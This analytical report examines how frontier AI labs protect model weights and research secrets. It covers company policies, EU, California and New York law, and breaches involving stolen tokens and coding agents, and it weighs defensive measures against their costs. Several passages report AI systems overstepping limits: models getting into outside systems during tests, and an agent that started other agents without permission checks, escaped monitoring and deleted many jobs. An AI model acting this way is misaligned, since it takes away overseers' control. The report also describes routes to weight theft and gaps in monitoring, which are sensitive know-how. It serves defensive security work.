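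Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Its only relevant passage on outside software recommends "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates" as a precaution against opportunistic theft. This is advice for the industry, though Anthropic says it expects to meet the set of recommendations that includes it.

In October 2024 Anthropic published a more specific list, as "non-binding descriptions" of the security it planned for ASL-3. The list included scans of outside software packages, a rule that only approved programs may run on employees' devices, and research tools that do not give direct access to the weights. It also included separate permissions for "training techniques and hyperparameters", the latter being the settings that control a training run. This is a rare mention of research secrets as something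 to protect in their own right. The security measures in version 3.4 cover the theft of models and tampering with them, and trade secrets appear mainly as a reason to withhold information from the public.

Neither text mentions access tokens held by an outside vendor. The planned rule about approved programs would not by itself address them, because restricting which programs may run on a laptop does not control what a remote service such as Context AI's does with a token.

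### The 2025 decision on insiders

Until May 2025 the ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an experienced engineer working for a foreign intelligence service. On 14 May Anthropic narrowed the standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and it put the standard into effect later that month.

Anthropic gave two reasons. First, it argued that the chemical and biological dangers that motivate ASL-3 arise when many people can use a model without safeguards. It considered a jailbreak that works on almost any request a more likely cause of this than theft, since only a few employees could steal the weights. Second, it said that the dangers from a model able to automate junior research work generally involve AI systems sabotaging the laboratory from within, which does not require stealing the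 weights.

The first argument is reasonable about how often an employee might steal weights, but it omits how far a single theft could spread. If one insider put the weights online, everyone would have access to a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not withdraw it the way it can fix a jailbreak. The second argument applied to the models of 2025. In its 2026 recommendations, Anthropic asks developers of systems that dramatically speed up AI research to prevent theft by states and serious harm by malicious employees, including the chief executive.

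The exclusion does not formally cover an outsider who has stolen an employee's account, so ASL-3 is still supposed to stop a criminal group that gets in this way. But many measures work against both outsiders and insiders, so a laboratory that does not promise to stop a determined researcher has less reason to build them. ASL-3 does include some of these measures, such as two-person approval.

The standard's coverage also depends on who counts as an insider. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services among the places where customers use its models. Some people at those companies presumably have physical or administrative access to the machines involved. If "insider" is defined narrowly, the standard would cover them as outsiders to be stopped, but a broad definition could exclude the most sophisticated of them from the standard.

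### From requirements to goals

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. If a model reached a certain level of ability, the company had to meet a corresponding standard. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for all developers. The company says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally.

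Its reason is a collective action problem. If one careful laboratory paused to improve its security while the others did not, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument has some force, since a state that cannot steal one laboratory's weights may be able to steal a rival's. It is weaker when applied to the theft of a laboratory's own model, because better security at Anthropic protects Anthropic's weights whatever OpenAI does, and does not necessarily require a pause.

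*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an outside commentary, describes the new policy as a list of worries and plans with little that is likely to constrain the company. It gives more weight to the regular risk reports, the published goals and the need for senior approval of major advances. Anthropic does promise in the policy to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises a delay if all its leading competitors can make such an argument and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either condition holds.

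Anthropic now sets out its security goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. According to the policy, these are public goals against which the company grades itself, "not hard commitments". In the version of 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. By 1 January 2027 it aims to have central records of all its critical development work, and to use AI to search them for intruders and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. If they cover the connected tools, these records could help catch someone using a researcher's stolen account.

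Anthropic has already changed goals in its roadmap and, to its credit, published the changes, which show that the roadmap's dates are forecasts. One project was to find out what research would be like on isolated networks, the kind of separation that RAND recommends at its highest security level. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that the company postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September 2026 so that staff could work on general hardening instead. In May, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October, it had built prototypes to measure the loss of productivity and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had not focused on physical security to match.

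#### A threshold reached before the security was ready

Anthropic's policy defines a threshold for automated research. Models reach it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress is running, or is expected to run, at double its normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. Once models reach the threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", a level meant to withstand leading state-backed groups.

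On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. In a technical report on its newest released model, dated one day earlier, the company said the model itself probably had not met it (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The two statements are compatible because Anthropic based its decision on the progress it expected from future models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had found it plausible that Anthropic's models passed an early warning threshold by mid-July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

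The October roadmap had suggested that this level of automation might arrive as soon as early 2027, by which time Anthropic expected to have achieved most of its goals. The announcement came almost eight months before the target date for the broad security improvements, while ASL-3 still excluded the state attackers that SL4 is designed to stop. Anthropic has not broken a promise, because SL4 is only a recommendation. But its policy requires little when the threshold is reached. The clearest automatic consequence is outside review of any risk report with significant redactions.

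### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's main policy is its *Preparedness Framework*, last fully revised in April 2025. Under this policy, OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model under development reaches the "Critical" level, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This requirement matters for theft because an unreleased model on a research system may be both the most valuable and the least protected.

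OpenAI concluded that its rules were inadequate in August 2026, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a security test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, began rewriting the rules, and tightened network access and permissions across its research systems.

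OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access, that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds, and that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use and then to release. OpenAI adopted these measures mainly to contain its own models, but they should also hamper a human thief who reaches the training systems. The paper describes them as current practice, which OpenAI can change more easily than a commitment. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* also lists access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and an insider-risk programme. The list shows which defences exist, but readers would need to know their strength and coverage to judge which attackers they would stop.

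In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices meet the new laws. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must review the document at least once a year and update it if "new integrations raise risk". In context this probably means new ways of building a model into products, so the requirement is unlikely to make OpenAI reassess security whenever an employee connects an assistant to Slack.

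OpenAI also made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it became a public benefit corporation. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. This commitment is harder for OpenAI to withdraw than a policy on its website, but it governs the reasons for a decision and leaves the level of security to the directors.

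Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels directly. Its September 2025 version recommends roughly SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and roughly SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Like Anthropic, Google argues that these security measures lose much of their value if only one developer adopts them, and it presents them as recommendations for the field.

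| Text | What it says about security | Kind of statement | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, company plan | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Voluntary commitment | Chief executive and a responsible officer |
| Anthropic's policy, industry recommendations | About SL4 for automated research | Recommendation | No single company is bound |
| Anthropic's roadmap | Most of a list of improvements by July 2027 | Goal | Anthropic grades itself |
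| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Reduce risks before deployment, or during development at the Critical level | Voluntary commitment | Company leadership |
| OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* | No live internet access in frontier training | Current practice | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate research | Recommendation | Google DeepMind |

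All these companies can change their terms. Anthropic's chief executive and responsible officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest. The company must publish each new version, with a record of the differences, by the day it takes effect. This prevents secret changes, but the public may get no advance notice.

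### Who checks the promises

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders may reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Anthropic's chief executive and responsible officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, but the board and the trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being just as risky.

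Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it has followed its own procedures. Under the policy, this review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the company wrote and approved a report on weight security without testing whether anyone could steal the weights.

Outside assessments of the substance are newer and vary in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, relying only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results.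 Anthropic and other companies had also pledged, in a White House accord, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

The first results show how protecting research secrets can hinder outside checks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, but they no longer have to rely on Anthropic's alone.

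These assessments concern automated research and the behaviour of models. Assessing weight security would need different expertise and would probably involve attempted break-ins. Giving evaluators employee-like access also creates more outside accounts that an intruder might steal. Those accounts therefore need to be well secured, but the risk is not a good reason to refuse outside review.

### When practice falls short of policy

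A published promise is evidence of what a company intends, but it does not prove that every system follows the policy, that the measures work, or that they would withstand an attacker who has studied them. Anthropic says that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

Anthropic's own reports describe safeguards that it had adopted but did not apply everywhere. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons did not run on traffic from contractors who gave feedback on its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the August report. Employers, not Anthropic, had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would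 have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

This failure did not endanger the weights, but it is relevant because it lasted eleven months, involved a route through outside suppliers and affected one of the company's most prominent safeguards. A forgotten exception in a rule about tokens or network access could last just as long, and a thief would have more reason than a contractor to look for one.

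Another incident, described in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, happened closer to the weight environment. An employee gave an AI agent a loosely defined task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the additional agents, so the company learned of the problem from the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents. Its after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

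It is unclear whether the cluster held weights or whether the agents could have read them. But the incident gives reason to doubt that good monitoring on most systems extends to the most important ones. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August.

The August report also gives Anthropic's account of how contractors gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, probably in the same incident Bloomberg reported. Contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, which worked for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and says nobody accessed any model weights.

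Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during evaluations because a misconfigured environment run by a third party gave them internet access. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the company had not fully answered questions about these cases. Casar wanted to know which events the company had disclosed to any government body and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. What a laboratory discloses to the government depends partly on what the law requires it to report.

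### What the law requires

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

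The Act does not define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. METR (2025) drew on that chapter to write a sample policy for a hypothetical developer.

Each signatory must name the attackers that its security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. It encrypts unreleased weights, controls who has access to them, screens staff and has outsiders test its defences. It also keeps a register of the devices and places where it stores these weights, which would help with the copies that researchers leave on ordinary machines. The Code does not prescribe a RAND level, so a company can comply while accepting that a leading state might steal its weights. A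 signatory that leaves out sophisticated insiders, as ASL-3 does, would have to explain which insiders it defends against.

The chapter is mostly about model weights. A developer could follow all its specific rules on storing weights and still let an outside assistant read every research document, although the general rules on logins and access would make that assistant's connection harder to steal.

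Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including the theft of its weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of becoming aware of it. They do not have to announce the breach to the public.

#### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification "by internal or external parties".

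SB 53 makes a company's description of its own protections enforceable but sets no minimum level of protection. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as ignoring the company's framework or making a materially misleading statement about it. A company may weaken its framework, but it must publish any significant change within 30 days and give its reasons. This gives developers an incentive to promise less, because stronger security commitments are harder to meet and falling short risks a penalty.

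SB 53 does not necessarily make a laboratory's well-known safety policy enforceable. Anthropic states in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for a similar purpose. A promise made only in a voluntary policy may therefore have little legal force under SB 53, apart from the law's rule against misleading statements.

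Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign state copied a laboratory's best model and nobody was hurt, that part of the law would not require a report.

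#### New York and other reporting duties

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it much closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report any safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

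| Law | Status in December 2026 | Duty to secure weights | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | In force and enforceable | Adequate protection; the Code lists measures | 5 days for theft of weights |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow the company's own practices | 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow the company's own framework | 72 hours for a safety incident |

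*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three federal bills, none yet law, that would create a regulator for frontier AI.

Older laws sometimes require faster disclosure. European privacy law generally gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data. A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. If Anthropic completes its share sale, this rule could force it to announce a theft of weights that SB 53 would let it keep from the public. That would depend largely on whether the company judged the theft material, and the rule allows a delay if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

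All these deadlines start when the company discovers or assesses an incident. Suppose a state-backed intruder copies a laboratory's weights on 1 March, and the laboratory notices on 1 July, after 122 days, the median Mandiant found for espionage. A signatory of the EU Code would have until 6 July to report the theft. In California the deadline would be 16 July if somebody had already been hurt; otherwise there would be no deadline. By either date the thief would have had the model for more than four months. The report might help other laboratories look for the same intruder if the authorities passed on a warning.

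The law is weaker still on research secrets. If the 2023 theft of design details from OpenAI's staff forum happened today, the known facts suggest that SB 53 would not require a report. The EU Code's five-day rule might not apply either, since it concerns serious breaches involving a model. The stock exchange rule would apply only to a listed company that considered the loss material. An intruder who used a stolen assistant connection to read a year of research notes could therefore cause a serious loss that none of the new AI laws would require anyone to report.

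## Which protective measures address this path, and what they cost

The law leaves most security decisions to the laboratories. They can stop an intruder before the intruder gains access to a connected tool, while the intruder is using it, or on the way from the workspace to the weights. Few of the available measures are new or specific to AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took many of theirs from guidance by NIST and by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

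### Before an intruder gains access

A company can restrict which applications its employees connect. In Google Workspace, according to the security firm Averlon, an administrator can set unreviewed applications to "Don't allow" and then approve particular ones, some only for specific kinds of data. An employee who tries a blocked application can see an explanation. Averlon argues that this setting would have prevented the authorisation behind the Vercel breach. That is probably right, since Context AI says Vercel's own settings appear to have let the employee grant broad permissions. Requiring approval would have done little to protect Drift's customers, because a reviewer would have seen an ordinary sales tool.

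Once a tool is approved, its scopes determine how much an intruder could reach through it. Avakian, the former Pennsylvania security chief, told Plumb that companies should examine a coding agent's credential, and what it gives access to, before the agent itself. An agent that only explains code does not need permission to edit it. But an agent with narrow permissions stops working whenever a task needs something outside them, which may be why people tick every box in the consent window.

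Managed devices are computers whose settings the company controls centrally. At ISL2, a laboratory enforces encryption and updates on them and can erase a lost machine remotely. At ISL3, researchers may not use personal computers for sensitive work, and they keep general web browsing separate from it. Anthropic also blocks programs that are not on an approved list, which it says stops less sophisticated malware. Such a list would normally block the game cheats that apparently infected a Context AI employee's computer, but a laboratory cannot manage its vendors' laptops.

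A laboratory can delay new software packages by refusing any version published too recently. OpenAI was introducing this setting, along with software that checks where new packages come from, when the TanStack worm arrived. A laboratory can also pin its packages, using one checked version of each until somebody approves a newer one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend pinning at ISL3 and refer readers to NIST's guidance on secure software development.

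Delaying updates also delays the fixes they contain. Hacktron's researchers say they got into OpenAI's forum partly because a security fix had not been carried over to the version of the image component in use. A laboratory that holds back every update for two weeks would leave known flaws open for two weeks, so it needs a quick way to approve urgent fixes. But having no delay can do more harm. After the TanStack attack, OpenAI hired a forensic firm, temporarily restricted the release of new code and had to re-sign its applications for four operating systems.

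### While the connection is in use

A stolen token is less useful if it expires soon. At ISL3, administrators get powerful access only for a limited time and with a stated reason, such as a support ticket. An assistant that works unattended is harder to restrict in this way. Konthalapally notes in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* that the Drift intruder stole refresh tokens as well as access tokens, so the usual one-hour limit on access tokens offered little protection. A laboratory could make employees reconnect their assistants every week, but they might get used to pressing "Allow" without reading the request.

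Making a stolen token useless outside its proper setting is more effective. One way is to accept it only from network addresses the vendor has declared. A vendor's servers usually connect from a fairly fixed range, and Okta says both Drift and Gainsight had published theirs before the attacks. Okta used these restrictions and lost nothing. CyberScoop reports that Zscaler, another security company, had customers' contact details and the text of some support cases exposed.

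Another method, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties the token to the application that requested it. The application uses a secret key to sign a new proof with every request. The service checks both the proof and the token, so a thief who has copied only the token cannot use it. The application and the service must both support the method.

Okta, which sells products that do this, says it had to route all staff through a company network with known exit points before it could restrict its own employees' logins by address. It also found that many software vendors do not offer address restrictions, so a customer may have to choose between a useful tool and a secure connection. Neither method helps much against an intruder inside the vendor's own systems, because requests from there use approved addresses and valid keys.

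Coding agents often run under an employee's identity, as Codex did in the Hacktron test. Avakian recommends giving each agent its own identity instead, with short-lived credentials and the narrowest possible permissions. The laboratory can then give the agent less access than its user has, and withdraw that access without locking the user out. It can also tell from its logs whether the person or the agent opened a file. Someone who takes over the user's account can still give the agent orders, but the separate identity limits what those orders can achieve.

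Logs of what an assistant reads are useful only if somebody can recognise unusual reading, which is difficult when the assistant is meant to search widely for research. Okta advises limiting each connection to a specified network and application, so that anything else stands out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest alarms for particular patterns, such as repeated copying from several research compartments into one place. A customer also depends on its vendors for logs. In the Drift case, Larsen and colleagues found that the underlying logs had survived the intruder's attempt to hide the exports.

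The vendor may also be able to detect an intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the intruder set up automated workflows in Salesloft's GitHub account. An alert could have caught that change months before customers lost any data.

### Between the workspace and the weights

With separate accounts, the login for mail and chat does not give access to the weight environment. A researcher does routine work from an ordinary account, switches to one with more access for a specific task, and then switches back. Separate networks add a barrier because the weight environment accepts connections only at a few points, which the laboratory can watch closely.

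Stored keys can undo this separation, so a laboratory also has to protect the keys. Vercel, whose "sensitive" variables apparently stayed protected during the breach, has since strengthened its default settings for environment variables. It also warned customers that stolen keys may still give access to other systems after the project that held them is deleted.

Approval by two people protects against the takeover of a single account. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission at the time of the request. The access expires automatically. An intruder who stole one employee's session would still need the physical key and would have to deceive or compromise a colleague. Anthropic has similar rules for changes to important code, including extra reviews and designated owners, and it uses Claude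 to help review routine changes. It says these controls do not significantly slow its engineers, though it has published no measurements.

#### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data restricts how fast information can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic, which introduced such limits in May 2025, explains that the size of the weights helps the defender, because a thief must either take a long time to move them or produce unusual traffic that security systems can detect and block. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being noticed, even after compromising much of the company's other security.

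Limiting outbound data is the best defence against the last step in stealing the weights, because it still works when earlier defences have failed. Its effectiveness depends on how low the limits become and how quickly somebody responds to an alarm. Legitimate work also moves large files, so staff will ask for exceptions. Anthropic called its first limits "preliminary", and in the same month it listed reducing the exceptions to its security controls as work it still had to do.

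Setting the limits made Anthropic better at detecting and responding to intrusions, because it had to learn how data normally left its systems. Anthropic also sees the limits as preparation for keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, should that become necessary.

### How the measures compare with four cases

The entries in this table are judgements made in hindsight. "Prevented" means the measure would probably have stopped the breach, and "limited" means it reduced the damage or probably would have done so. Each entry gives the main fact behind the judgement.

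| Measure | Salesloft Drift | Vercel | TanStack at OpenAI | Hacktron test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator approval of applications | Not affected: companies had chosen to connect Drift | Prevented: an employee could grant "Allow All" alone | Not affected: the malware came in a package | Not affected: the researchers used OpenAI's own Codex |
| Narrow scopes | Limited: the intruder could read only mailboxes connected to Drift | Limited: the employee had granted broad permissions | Limited: the malware reached only repositories the two employees could open | Limited: Codex could propose changes as well as read |
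| Delay on new packages | Not affected: the intruder used stolen tokens | Not affected: the intruder used a stolen token | Prevented: OpenAI says the new settings would have blocked the download | Not affected: the forum's image component lacked a fix |
| Short-lived tokens and keys | Limited: the intruder also had refresh tokens, but the data contained lasting keys | Limited: customers' stolen keys could work until replaced | Limited: OpenAI had to replace every credential in the repositories | Not affected: Codex had a live connection to GitHub |
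| Tokens tied to a network or application | Prevented: this blocked a stolen token at Okta | Prevented: the intruder apparently used a token taken from Context AI | Limited: the malware took credentials out of the repositories | Not affected: the researchers worked through Codex itself |
| Logs with live alerts | Limited: the intruder explored Cloudflare's account for days before copying data | Limited: Vercel's logs recorded who read variables | Limited: OpenAI noticed the activity and isolated the devices | Limited: the researchers took hours to get from the forum to the code |
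| Separate accounts and networks | Limited: the intruder did not reach Cloudflare's infrastructure | Limited: an office account led to internal systems | Limited: OpenAI found no compromise of production systems | Prevented: one login served both the forum and Codex |
| Approval by two people | Not affected: Drift already had access to the data | Limited: one employee's account was enough to get inside | Limited: the repositories held signing certificates | Not affected: Codex already had access to the repository |
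| Limits on outgoing data | Not affected: the Cloudflare export took about three minutes | Not affected: the stolen variables were short text | Not affected: only credentials left | Not affected: the researchers took no code |

The entries for Drift and Vercel describe only what the customer could have done. They leave out what the vendor could have done because Salesloft had not explained the first break-in or, as CyberScoop noted, why it stored customers' tokens in the cloud. The entry on tied tokens at Vercel assumes that the intruder used the token from outside Context AI's systems, which neither company has confirmed.

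No single measure would have prevented all four breaches. The best-supported entries in the table are those where the measure was in use, as at Okta, or where the victim identified the missing protection, as OpenAI did. The table also makes the measures look more effective than they are, because it matches them to known attacks, while a laboratory has to choose its measures before it knows which attack is coming. An intruder stopped by one measure might also have looked for another way in.

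### Why isolation protects research secrets less well

Limits on outgoing data would have made no difference in any of the four cases, because the intruders wanted text and credentials or, in Hacktron's case, only proof of access. They would not protect research secrets either, because a training recipe can fit in an email too small to trigger a limit designed to catch weights, and someone can pass it on in conversation without using the network.

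Isolation also protects research secrets less well than it protects weights. A laboratory can keep weights on a few servers, but researchers have to read, discuss and change the ideas they work with. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think complete isolation of research secrets may be infeasible, so they rely on compartments instead.

Other measures track sensitive information using labels. At ISL3, sensitive files are labelled, and the computer blocks copying them to unapproved places. At ISL4, the operating system also labels anything made from a labelled file. But if an assistant on a vendor's server summarises a labelled document, the laboratory's operating system cannot label the summary, because the vendor's computer produced it. This is a good reason for ISL4's ban on outside coding assistants in sensitive work.

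A laboratory can also give each person or team a slightly different copy of a sensitive document, or plant false details and watch for them elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite joint guidance from CISA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and other agencies for this kind of marking of copies. The marks may reveal whose account a document came from, but only after someone else has read it.

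### Slower research

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 measures to add little to the daily burden, and expect researchers to start noticing the restrictions at ISL3. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how the whole organisation works, with controls on travel, remote work and publications, and perhaps on-site housing at ISL5. For the most sensitive ISL5 work, nobody would be allowed to belong to two compartments. Dr Chen, the fictional data researcher, could not help the training team without losing her own team's access, even though AI research often advances by combining work from different teams.

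The experts in the study generally agreed that the threat was real and that strict security would be expensive, even though some favoured it and others worried about productivity. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption at a particular organisation, which depends on how valuable its secrets are and how soon they will become public anyway.

Staff are one cost that a laboratory can count. Anthropic's security standard anticipated that 5 to 10 per cent of employees would need to work on security, and in May 2025 the company reported 5.2 per cent in security and related jobs. The time that everyone else loses is harder to measure, but a hypothetical example shows why a rule may suit weights and not documents. Suppose that 100 researchers each need access to weights twice a week, and that each approval takes a colleague five minutes:

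100 × 2 × 5 = 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours a week.

If the same rule covered every research document, and each researcher opened 200 a week, the approvals would take:

100 × 200 × 5 = 100,000 minutes, or about 1,667 hours a week.

That is the full working time of about 42 people. They would probably also stop reading the requests carefully, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did after approving dozens of harmless commands. Two-person approval is therefore practical for weights and a few of the most valuable documents, but not for ordinary research.

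Some of the strictest measures also take years to prepare, particularly secure buildings and staff vetting. A laboratory that waits until its models need this protection will not have it in time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise starting early, even if the laboratory is unsure whether it will ever need ISL4.

### Unapproved tools and the laboratory's own assistant

If the approved assistant is poor or takes weeks to get, staff may use another one. Verizon found that the use of personal accounts is common, but did not establish that strict rules cause it. The Vercel employee's reason for signing up for Context AI is also unknown. A laboratory can block connections to work accounts, but a researcher can still paste a document into a personal account, where the laboratory has no log and no token to revoke. Fast reviews and a good approved assistant are therefore partly security measures.

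Frontier laboratories make some of the best assistants, so they could use their own instead of a vendor's. This would remove the weakness behind the Drift and Vercel breaches, but not the broad access that Hacktron's researchers used. Staff may also trust an internal tool with more than they would trust an outside one. Laboratories should therefore apply the same narrow scopes, separate identities and logs to their own assistants.

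An assistant trained on the laboratory's internal documents creates a further risk because it may repeat their contents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise against using highly sensitive research to train models that outsiders can use. Any model trained on such research should stay within the same security boundary as the documents, and its weights need protection as research secrets too.

A laboratory can also run a vendor's assistant on its own computers. Context AI says its current business product works this way, even on networks with no outside connection. The vendor then holds no tokens that an intruder could steal from its cloud, but the laboratory has to maintain the system and check each update, since a tampered version would run inside its network.
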